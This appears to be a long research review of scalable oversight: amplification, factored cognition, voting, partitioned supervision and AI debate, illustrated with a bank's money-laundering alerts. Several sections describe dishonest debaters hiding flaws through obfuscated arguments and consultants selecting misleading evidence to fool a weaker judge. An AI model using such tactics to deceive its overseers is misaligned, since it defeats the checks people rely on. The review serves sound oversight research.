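Researchers first proposed decomposition as a way to train AI on tasks that people can split up but cannot solve. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method called iterated amplification. An expert splits a question, an AI answers the parts, and the expert combines the answers. The developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly, so it can handle harder parts in the next round.

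In their experiments, a computer program stood in for the expert, and the tasks were algorithmic, such as finding distances in a graph. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The experiments showed that the training method can work when a good way to split the task is already known, but did not test whether people can split real decisions.

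Factored cognition is the related idea that many people can solve a hard problem together even if each sees only a small piece of it. The research organization Ought (2020) tested this with film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, along with sub-claims and short supporting quotations. A second expert added opposing quotations. Each judge then saw just one step of the argument, and a claim passed only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

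Without evidence, judges did no better than chance. With sub-claims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. However, Ought chose the cutoffs for "likely" after seeing the results. With other reasonable cutoffs, accuracy fell from 69% to between 55% and 59%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one of these other settings. In eight, judges did not notice that part of the claim had no evidence. The bank's reviewers would have the same difficulty with closed alerts, where the important fact is often a missing order or an unexplained payment. In debate, by contrast, an opponent chooses which part the judge examines, though a dishonest argument can still be so complicated that the opponent cannot find the faulty step.

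### Properties that only the whole has

Some of the film reviews praised a film over a whole paragraph without any one sentence doing so. Payment loops pose the same problem in a more extreme form. Suppose twelve accounts each pay the next, and the twelfth pays the first. The bank divides them among four reviewers:

| Reviewer | Accounts | Money arrives from | Money leaves for |
|---|---|---|---|
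| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 10, 11, 12 | 9 | 1 |

The bank asks each reviewer whether the accounts they are reviewing contain a loop. Each sees an ordinary chain of payments and correctly answers no. The bank wrongly concludes that there is no loop. Better training or a second opinion would not help, because none of the reviewers made a mistake.

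If the reviewers had been asked instead to report where money arrived from and where it went, as in the last two columns, anyone could have joined the four chains into a loop. But this becomes impractical on the bank's full graph. If the bank divides 2,000 accounts among four reviewers at random, about 7,500 of the 10,000 transfers will run between accounts assigned to different reviewers, and whoever combines the reports will have to read most of the graph. It is easier to have a program find the loops and have people judge whether the accounts in each one had a legitimate reason to pay each other.

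A property is local if short answers about the parts are enough to determine the answer for the whole. Otherwise it is global. The same data can have both:

| Data | Local: visible in one part | Global: visible only across parts |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | A payment without a matching order | Money that returns to where it started |
| Code | A password written into a file | One file sends a price in cents and another reads it as dollars |
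| Molecules | A chemical group known to be toxic | Whether the molecule binds to its target |
| Supply chains | A delivery dated before its order | A mill that uses the same 100 tons of documented cotton to justify sales to three importers |

Two molecules can be mirror images of each other, made of the same chemical groups, and yet only one may bind to a given protein. A chemist who judged every group correctly could not tell from those judgments which molecule binds.

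Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, studied the same distinction in language models that read long documents in pieces. They divide the loss in quality into three parts:

total loss = task loss + combination loss + model loss

Task loss is error caused by the split itself, even when every part is answered perfectly. Combination loss comes from combining good answers badly, and model loss comes from mistakes on the parts. As an example of task loss, suppose two workers must find the second-smallest number across two lists, 3, 8, 9 and 4, 5, 7, and each worker sees only one list. If each reports the second-smallest number in their list, they report 8 and 5, and the right answer, 4, is lost. Having each worker report their two smallest numbers avoids this.

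In their experiments, splitting documents helped with summaries and with many questions about the text, because the models made more mistakes as the input grew longer. It failed when the models had to identify a character in a dialogue, because the clues were spread throughout. The models date from 2024, and current ones may handle long documents better. A more lasting result is that testing each piece size on five documents was enough to find the best size for question answering. The bank could similarly use a few cases whose answers it knows to test several ways of splitting an alert.

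### Splitting code without hiding the rest

Bugs often span more than one part of a program. *RepoAudit* (2025) describes an AI agent that follows data from function to function. The agent found 40 real bugs, 21 of which involved more than one function. A language model found only one of the 40 when the researchers gave it the relevant functions one at a time, and 10 when they gave it related functions together. The comparison favors the agent because it includes only bugs the agent had already found, but that does not affect the gap between one and 10. The agent also raised 11 false alarms, and its audits averaged $2.54 and 26 minutes per project.

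A reviewer can be responsible for one part and still have access to the others. For example, the bank could assign each reviewer a few accounts and let them look up the rest. Reviewers also need a way to report a problem that extends beyond their own part. In *PROBE* (2026), an AI model sorts past fixes to a program into separate bugs and is instructed to keep a single record of any bug shared by several files, listing every file. The bank's reviewers could likewise report a suspicious chain of payments once, listing every account in it.

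Human code reviewers also have trouble with connections between files. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,327 reviewers described the challenges of reviewing changes to several files. These included tracing how one file affects another and noticing that a file is missing from the change. Rahman and colleagues found the fewest later bug fixes for changes of around ten files, and they suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context. Smaller parts are therefore not always easier to judge, and a good split keeps closely connected files or accounts together.

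### How errors add up

Even a valid split can fail because people make mistakes on the parts. If a conclusion depends on 100 sub-judgments, and each is right 99% of the time, all of them are right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For all of them to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right 99.95% of the time.

Suppose the bank approves a closed alert only if all 100 sub-claims pass. It would then wrongly object to 63% of the alerts that the AI had closed correctly. If reviewers caught 99% of false sub-claims, an alert with one false sub-claim would almost never pass. But if they caught only 25%, it would pass 28% of the time, not far below the 37% for correct closures. The bakery's conclusion is more robust, since a mistake about one small café need not change it. Random checks can verify conclusions of this kind.

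The bank can reduce errors by having several reviewers judge each sub-claim and taking the majority answer. If they make mistakes independently, the chance that all 100 majority answers are right rises quickly:

| Reviewers per sub-claim | Each right 99% of the time | Each right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 97% | 6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 42% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 91% |

A more economical method is to keep asking until one answer is ahead by k votes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, give the chance that the right answer wins a two-way race, where p is the chance that a single vote is right:

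P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 2, all 100 answers are right 99% of the time. This takes about 204 judgments on average, compared with 300 for three reviewers per sub-claim. Two reviewers judge each sub-claim, and others join only if the first two disagree.

Meyerson and colleagues used this method with k = 3 on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, completed it without an error, choosing one move at a time. But the researchers supplied the strategy, and every move had one right answer. Voting can make a model extremely reliable at following a known procedure, though judging whether a payment makes business sense is much harder.

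### When reviewers share mistakes

The voting worked partly because the model rarely repeated an error. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong twice. When people or models make the same mistakes, voting helps much less and can even increase errors. Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 10% of cases, and exactly two of them share each mistake. The majority is then wrong 15% of the time. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a majority can be wrong at most twice as often as its average member.

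Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors in 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The tasks included judging whether short programs, some with bugs planted by the researchers, were correct. On a scale where 0 means errors are independent and 1 means they coincide as much as possible, models from different families typically scored about 0.6. Repeated answers from the same model typically scored 1, so a second answer added almost nothing.

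They also calculate how often a majority is wrong when the number of voters grows without limit:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of each voter, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, the majority is still wrong 4.9% of the time, however many voters there are. The chance that all 100 sub-judgments are right is then less than 1%, compared with 91% for nine independent reviewers. The formula assumes that all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, so it is only a guide.

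Tests of real panels also found little or no benefit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points and cost three times as much.

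Human reviewers with the same training and instructions may also make the same mistakes, so the bank gains more from different kinds of checks than from more votes. One reviewer can compare the hotel's payments with its orders while another telephones the hotel. A simple majority may be the wrong rule. If missing a launderer is far worse than a needless investigation, one objection out of three could be enough to reopen an alert. Li and Hai found that choosing the number of votes based on how serious each kind of error is and the pattern of shared errors reduced losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority.

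### Experts who can only rule out answers

Sometimes nobody can give the right answer because the question spans several specialties, but each specialist can tell whether it belongs to their own. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate an AI's accuracy from these limited judgments, which divides the judging among specialists without splitting the decision itself.

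Suppose the bank's AI has named the crime behind each of 250 confirmed laundering cases, choosing from fraud, drug dealing, bribery, tax evasion and smuggling. The bank has one specialist for each crime, and for each case it asks one of them, picked at random, whether the case belongs to their field. About 50 answers will be "yes", which identifies the crime. The other 200 or so will be "no", which rules out only one of the five crimes. Yin and colleagues call this second kind of answer a complementary label.

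Suppose that in 10 of those 200 cases, the AI had named the very crime the specialist ruled out. These are certain errors, but there must be others. When the AI is wrong, a randomly chosen wrong option matches its answer one time in four. The 10 visible errors therefore suggest about 40 in total, which puts the AI's accuracy at 160 out of 200, or 80%. The general formula is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

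where A is the estimated accuracy, K is the number of options and q is the share of cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out option. Here K is 5 and q is 190/200, so A = 4 × 0.95 − 3 = 0.80. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average.

This estimate is much less precise than one based on right answers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 92%, whereas 200 right answers would give roughly 74% to 86%. Matching that precision takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many cases, or 950 here. The bank can also use the 50 "yes" answers. If the AI was right about 41 of them, a weighted average of the two estimates is 81%, plus or minus 8 points.

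Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. GPT-5-nano answered 78.0% of 9,795 ten-option exam questions correctly. Estimates from 300 ruled-out options averaged 77.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Combining 300 right answers with 2,700 ruled-out options gave an average of 78.0% and a standard deviation below 2 points. The method did worse when a model sorted 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Ruled-out options alone gave an accuracy estimate of 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from right answers, because the estimate is very noisy when there are many options and accuracy is low.

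No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from the known answers, so every "no" was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If the bank's specialists wrongly rejected 10% of the cases that belonged to their field, an AI that was right 80% of the time would appear to be right about 73% of the time. The bank must also choose the specialists at random. If specialists could pick which cases to reject, they would tend to pick obvious ones, where the AI is less likely to be wrong, and the estimate would be too high.

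The method suits questions with several possible answers, such as which component of a large system caused a failure. Yin and colleagues suggest asking engineers whether a bug comes from the component they maintain. The engineers' answers would give an estimate of how often the AI identifies the right component, but would not reveal most of its individual mistakes. The method cannot check whether the bank was right to close an alert, because that question has only two answers, and anyone who can rule out one already knows the other.

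## Debate in theory: deciding from a few pieces of evidence

A reviewer who can read 60 of an alert's 10,000 transfers will almost certainly miss the four that form a loop. In a debate, one AI model, the defender, argues that the bank was right to close the alert. A second model, the challenger, has to find those four transfers and argue that the bank was wrong. The judge reads only the transfers the two models point to.

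Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a game:

1. Both models see the question and all the data, and each states its answer.
2. They take turns making short statements. If the data are too large for the judge to read, they can reveal small pieces.
3. The judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

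Debate was originally meant for training models. Models that play many such games should learn that honesty wins, and can then answer questions without a debate. But a bank could also hold debates about individual alerts.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, debate helps with closed alerts, where the AI claims that something is absent. The defender has no short way to prove that there is no suspicious loop, but if there is one, the challenger can show its four transfers. The defender might reply that all four accounts belong to one company that was repaying a loan, and the challenger might answer that the loan agreement is dated after the payments. Each reply could change the judge's mind, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing to add, even if the judge feels sure earlier. If the challenger finds no loop, that supports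 closing the alert only to the extent that the challenger would have found a loop if there were one.

A short debate can spare a judge from examining a vast number of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on more continuations than anyone could examine, but a beginner can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score. In theory, perfect debaters could convince a judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the class of problems whose answers have a short proof that can be checked quickly.

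Sums are a simple example. Suppose the defender understates how much of the money in the 10,000 transfers went abroad. It must also give separate totals for the first 5,000 transfers and the last 5,000. At least one of these must be wrong, and the challenger says which. The defender then splits that half in two, and so on. After 14 rounds, they disagree about a single transfer, which the judge can look up.

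This works because the total is a sum. Irving and colleagues are less sure about conclusions that weigh many kinds of evidence, since a debate follows only one line of argument. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

### Cross-examination

The judge can avoid following 14 rounds if the defender writes out all its work in advance. This is cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge then has to read. Everyone first agrees on a procedure made of elementary steps, each of which combines two bits (zeros or ones) into one. The debate then goes like this:

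1. The defender carries out the whole procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. The challenger either accepts the work or names one step whose result does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads that step's number, its result and its inputs, and ignores everything else.
4. If the result is wrong, the challenger wins. Otherwise, the defender wins.

If the defender's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps would have led to the right answer. If every step is correct, the challenger has no error to name. When a step uses the original data, the judge looks at the data directly, so the defender cannot invent a transfer.

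The number of bits the judge has to read is at most

log₂(size) + 3

where size is the number of steps. For about a million steps, the step's number takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The result adds one bit and the inputs add two, for a total of 23. A billion steps would need only 33. The judge cannot manage with much less, since an answer that depends on every bit of a million-bit input requires reading at least 20 bits.

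In a bank, the steps would be larger, such as "account 917 held $1,200 and received $3,000, so it then held $4,200". The judge would read a few figures instead of three bits, but would still check only one step. The conclusion doesn't have to be robust, unlike in the single-AI proofs of Chen and colleagues, which rely on random checks.

However, the calculation assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger always finds the wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for debaters with limited power and whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

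### Flaws that neither side can find

When an argument is too long to write out, the defender can split it into parts and let the challenger choose which part to examine. A dishonest defender can split a false claim so that neither side knows which part is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose one of the 2,000 accounts in an alert belongs to a money launderer. Both AI models detect from the overall pattern of payments that someone in the network is laundering money, but they cannot explain this to the judge step by step. They also cannot identify the launderer. Only that customer's invoices would reveal who it is, and a person needs an hour to check the invoices of each customer.

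The defender claims that all 2,000 accounts are clean. It splits them into four groups of 500 and claims that each is clean. The challenger knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which. The defender splits the chosen group again, and after a few more guesses the judge checks one customer's invoices. In 1,999 cases out of 2,000, that customer is innocent and the defender wins.

The judge cannot solve this by believing a challenger who insists there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a correct closure. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which almost every part proves correct when checked.

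*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime, even when nobody can find its factors. A dishonest defender can claim the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges and say none contains a factor. Both debaters know this is false for some range, but finding that range would mean factoring the number. Arguments with flaws that neither debater could locate also appeared without prompting in earlier experiments, so the problem may be common in practice.

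### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to have the defender write everything down again. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extends cross-examination to arguments that include human judgments, such as whether a payment fits a customer's business. The defender predicts how a person would judge each step, the challenger names a step it disputes, and people judge only that step. "Doubly efficient" means that both sides can do their part with limited effort. An honest debater needs little more computing than solving the problem takes, and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

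People do not always agree, so in one version the defender gives a probability for each judgment. It might say that 75% of investigators would accept the hotel's payments to the bakery as ordinary. If the challenger objects, the bank asks a group of investigators. The defender wins if the share who accept the payments is close enough to 75%.

The number of investigators depends on K, which measures how much the conclusion changes when the judgments change. If the chance of a "yes" changes by at most one percentage point on each judgment, the chance of reaching the conclusion changes by less than K points. The number of answers needed grows with K². If any one of 10,000 judgments can make a conclusion fail, K can be as high as 10,000, and the method saves nothing. Debate can work without robust conclusions only when the judges are consistent.

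Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers about the disputed step, so "a constant number of judgments" in a theorem can be a large number. Proofs of this kind are rarely optimized for practical numbers, and about 40 answers would be enough to distinguish a true rate of 75% from one of 50%.

The greater limitation is that the defender must produce an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to write even when the AI's computation is short. For a large program, it would mean documenting why every piece of the code works. The bank's case is easier, because an AI could easily write one line about each of 10,000 transfers. But if the AI's decision came from a trained model that recognized a pattern across hundreds of features, those lines might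 not contain the real reason.

### Estimating which parts are false

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first described in 2025, the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. The defender (the "prover") splits its claim into a few sub-claims.
2. The challenger (the "estimator") gives a probability that each sub-claim is true.
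3. The defender picks a sub-claim and says whether the challenger's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach a question that the judge can answer.

The defender earns points for correctly identifying an error in the estimates, and more points for larger errors. It also earns points if the challenger's estimates in one round contradict those in the previous round. More points are at stake in each successive round, so the challenger cannot gain by lying early and correcting itself later.

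In the example of the hidden launderer, the challenger gives each group of 500 accounts a 75% chance of being clean. The dishonest defender must identify which estimate is wrong, but it cannot locate the launderer either, so it gains nothing on average by splitting the claim into parts that neither side can judge.

But suppose the defender is honest and all 2,000 accounts are clean, while the challenger falsely insists that one is not. The challenger can again give each group a 75% chance of being clean, and continue in the same way until it gives a single account a 99.95% chance. The judge finds that the account is clean, but the challenger was off by only 0.05 percentage points, so the defender earns almost nothing. The protocol rejects the true claim because it cannot distinguish that claim from the false one.

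An honest defender therefore needs a stable argument, meaning one with a small ρ (rho). If each sub-claim has at most a small probability ε of being misjudged, the probability that the conclusion is wrong is at most ρ × ε. The claim that all 2,000 accounts are clean has a ρ of 2,000, while a majority claim supported by two thirds of the evidence has a ρ of about 4. For code review, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the defender supply many tests, so that the case for the code does not depend on any one of them.

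The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the method could still fail for a particular customer. The computing power that the challenger may need grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 4,096 for four sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which was caused by a faulty definition of stability.

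### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that works for the same class of problems and gives a guarantee for each individual question. The challenger either shows that the defender's argument is too fragile or picks a sub-claim at random, and does not estimate probabilities in either case.

Suppose the bank will close an alert if most of the 99 business relationships in the network are genuine, which means at least 50. The defender identifies 66 as genuine. If most of the 99 are not genuine, at most 49 are, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even without knowing which ones are false, the challenger can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, slightly more than a quarter, of picking a false one.

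One relationship may still be too complicated for a person to judge, so the defender splits it into another 99 sub-claims, and then splits one of those again. If two thirds of the sub-claims support each conclusion, a false claim leads to a false sub-claim at least a quarter of the time at every level. After three levels, the judge sees a false statement with a probability of at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Repeating the debate raises the chance of catching the lie:

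1 − (63/64)¹⁹¹ ≈ 95%

So the judge needs to check about 191 statements, one per debate. The full tree would have 99³ = 970,299 statements at the bottom, most of which the defender never has to write.

For rules more complicated than a majority, the challenger gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. It uses the weights with the smallest possible total. That total, called the fractional block sensitivity, measures how fragile the argument is and is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate. The challenger then picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, which gives it at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one if the conclusion is wrong. In the example, each of the 66 supporting sub-claims gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

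Now suppose the defender says that only 50 of the 99 relationships are genuine. A single mistake would overturn the conclusion, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If the agreed limit on ρ is 4, the defender loses at once, even if its claim is true. Without the limit, three levels of such arguments would take about 374,000 debates to give the same 95% chance of catching a lie. To win, the defender has to find a stronger argument, for instance by obtaining more records. This protocol cannot confirm a true conclusion that has only fragile arguments behind it.

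Li and colleagues prove that no other rules could need far fewer human judgments on the same tree of sub-claims. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgments, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% chance of error, that is at least 58 judgments.

This limit applies when asking for a judgment is the only way to learn whether a statement at the bottom is true. It also counts the judgments that the challenger has to work out for itself, so it does not contradict the single check in cross-examination. Under this condition, no set of debate rules can rescue fragile arguments, but a challenger may still be able to recognize a false record in some other way, such as by searching for loops.

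The figure of 191 also depends on the judge never making a mistake. If the judge is wrong about 10% of statements, an honest defender will seem to be lying in about 19 of the 191 debates on average, and a dishonest one might seem to be lying in only about 21 or 22. The bank would need about 6,600 debates to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of each kind of error. Having several people reexamine each statement the judge rejects would probably take less work.

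### What debate needs from the data

All these protocols need a challenger that can and will do its part. In cross-examination, it must be able to find the flaw. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both sides, which makes them equally strong. But two copies may share blind spots, as with critics, so a bank might prefer a challenger from another developer, provided it is about as capable as the defender.

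A theorem that an honest debater can win also does not show that training will teach a model to win honestly. Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle. Both models become honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on what models can learn. The models' rewards matter too. If the bank paid one vendor for both models and judged it by how few alerts it escalated, the vendor would have little reason to supply an effective challenger.

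Both sides also need the same data. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) studies debates in which each side has a set of possible moves, such as pieces of evidence it could present. When neither side can see the other's possible moves, the paper gives a weaker guarantee against choosing the wrong winner and proves that no rule can do fundamentally better in general. The bank can give both models its payment records, if privacy rules allow. In a customs case, the importer may be the only party with the mill's production records, so a challenger could not tell which records the importer had left out.

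Finally, the debate must end with something that the judge can read and trust. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody ever shows the coin. The five kinds of data differ greatly in this respect:

| Data | Final piece of evidence | What it may not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | One payment in the bank's records | Whether the money came from a crime |
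| Computer networks | One log entry | Whether an intruder changed or deleted other entries |
| Code | One line, or the result of running it | Whether the program does what its users need |
| Supply chains | One invoice or delivery note | Whether the document is true |
| Molecules | One laboratory measurement | Whether the compound will work as a drug |

Code is the kind of structured data best suited to debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate in which the challenger claims that a function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the challenger disputes one call to a library, a package of existing code. The defender cites the library's documentation, but the challenger says that the live system uses a different version. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

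Judges can sometimes check a step even when they don't understand its terms. If both debaters accept that every X is a Y and that no Y is a Z, a judge can see that no X is a Z. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this, and they leave open whether people can do it well enough. Checking steps this way would not catch a false premise that both debaters accepted, such as a mistaken belief about how some network software behaves.

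Debate is least useful when the disputed fact is a prediction. Suppose one AI model predicts that a molecule binds to its target with an energy of −9 kilocalories per mole and the other predicts −6. The judge cannot tell which number is closer to the truth. Splitting the prediction into contributions from different atoms would only produce more numbers that nobody can check by reading. The debaters could still help a company decide what to measure by identifying the compound on which their predictions differ most. Laboratory work is slow and expensive, so the company could settle only a few of their disagreements by measurement.

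## Debate in experiments: when it helps the judge

In theory, ideal debaters can lead a judge who makes no mistakes to the right answer. Experiments test whether debate helps the people and AI models that would do the judging in practice. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone who has to accept or reject a single model's answer is already the judge in a consultancy. That includes a bank reviewer who reads the AI's reasons for closing an alert.

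The results depend on how much of the evidence the judge can see and how often the consultant is wrong. In many experiments, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Only 60 of the bank's 9,500 closures are wrong, so even if debate helps a judge more than such a consultant does, it may add little to the bank's current review.

### When only the debaters see all the evidence

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. The judge was more accurate with these pixels than with randomly chosen ones, but the experiment did not compare debate with consultancy.

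A 2026 version divides each picture into 36 cells and shows the judge four. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells, so a consultant that searches hard can often find four that make a wrong digit look right. On all six sets of pictures, consultancy became less accurate as the consultant grew more capable, while accuracy under debate held steady. But debate was at most 2.9% better than combining the judge's guesses from many random sets of cells.

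Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared once the researchers trained the judge on cells that a debater or consultant had selected. In one test on handwritten digits, the judge was then right 95.8% of the time with consultancy and at most 92.3% with debate. In this experiment, having an opponent mainly helped a judge that didn't account for how the evidence had been chosen. Reviewers who know that an AI shows them the records that favor its case might need an opponent less.

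Experiments with long texts are closer to the bank's problem, though most are from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), researchers hired human debaters, including about half of New York University's debate team. Judges answered questions about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that they could not read, but debaters could show them quotations, which the software certified as genuine. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, reports that judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and that their confidence matched their accuracy better. Many errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant passage.

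Khan and colleagues found the same advantage in 2024 with AI debaters. Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants did. Michael notes that the AI judge in that study believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which exaggerated consultancy's weakness. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a better-calibrated judge and still found that training models to win debates made the judge more accurate, while training consultants to persuade did not.

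The bank could imitate the certified quotations by linking every claim in a debate to the payment database. But a quotation from a story can usually be understood on its own, whereas a transfer of $3,000 from D to A means little without the transfers around it. Letting the judge look up a few facts may not solve this. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* set an honest debater against a dishonest one before a weaker judge who could check a limited number of their claims. As its title indicates, such checks can make the verdicts worse, possibly because a dishonest debater can surround a false claim with true ones, and a judge who happens to check the true ones becomes more trusting.

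### When the judge can see the evidence

In the text experiments, the judge lacked information that the debaters had. A reviewer may instead have all the information but not know how to interpret it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested this situation with mathematics, coding and logic questions, using weaker AI models as judges. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently produce better results than having the judges answer alone.

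The most detailed later evidence comes from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?* They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule that transforms colored grids. Both kinds of task have answers that a program can check, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong. A debate went like this:

1. A strong model, the proposer, solves the problem.
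2. A copy of it, the critic, decides whether the solution is right and gives its reasons.
3. Both can reply to each other.
4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is right.

In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages one score for recognizing right answers and another for recognizing wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who always agrees is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.38.

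| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

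The last column covers a sample of correct verdicts. The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two results are not. In plain accuracy, the three significant gains were smaller, at 8 to 11 points. They came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which is the improvement the bank needs for its closed alerts. The judges did not reject more right answers.

The judge scored about the same when it saw only the solution and the critic's first message, without the later replies, and for the three successful pairs it gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from a single independent critique. One commenter objected that this was not a debate, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version is not adversarial. Their results are thus better evidence for using critics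 than for the debate protocols that theorists study.

A June 2026 revision of *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics problems, and debate now improves on consultancy in five of eight comparisons. The revision also allows a more demanding comparison, with a judge who sees the solution but no argument for it. Debate beat the solution alone by 15 to 19 points for the three successful pairs in the table. But for gpt-oss on mathematics, which counts as a gain over consultancy, the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.750 with the solution alone. The proposer's argument had lowered the judge's score, and adding a critic only roughly restored it. A bank should therefore compare debate with reviewers who see only the records and the decision, as well as with reviewers who read the AI's reasons.

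### What separated success from failure

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that the three successful pairs met and the other two did not. First, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at solving the problem, or better at checking solutions than at producing them. Every critic in the experiment met both standards, including the two whose critiques did not help.

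The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's objection instead of repeating it. One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching diagram, with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of all its branches. The proposer's program rejected a total only if it was smaller than the number of nodes. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1, so a tree with three nodes cannot have a total of 3. The judge worked out for itself that the minimum for three nodes was 5, traced the program on that input and rejected the program.

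In another case, the program worked for every number from 1 upward but failed at 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table that appeared to check this, but the row for 0 described a special rule that the program did not contain. The judge then confidently rejected the objection, though it could have confirmed the error by reading a few lines of code.

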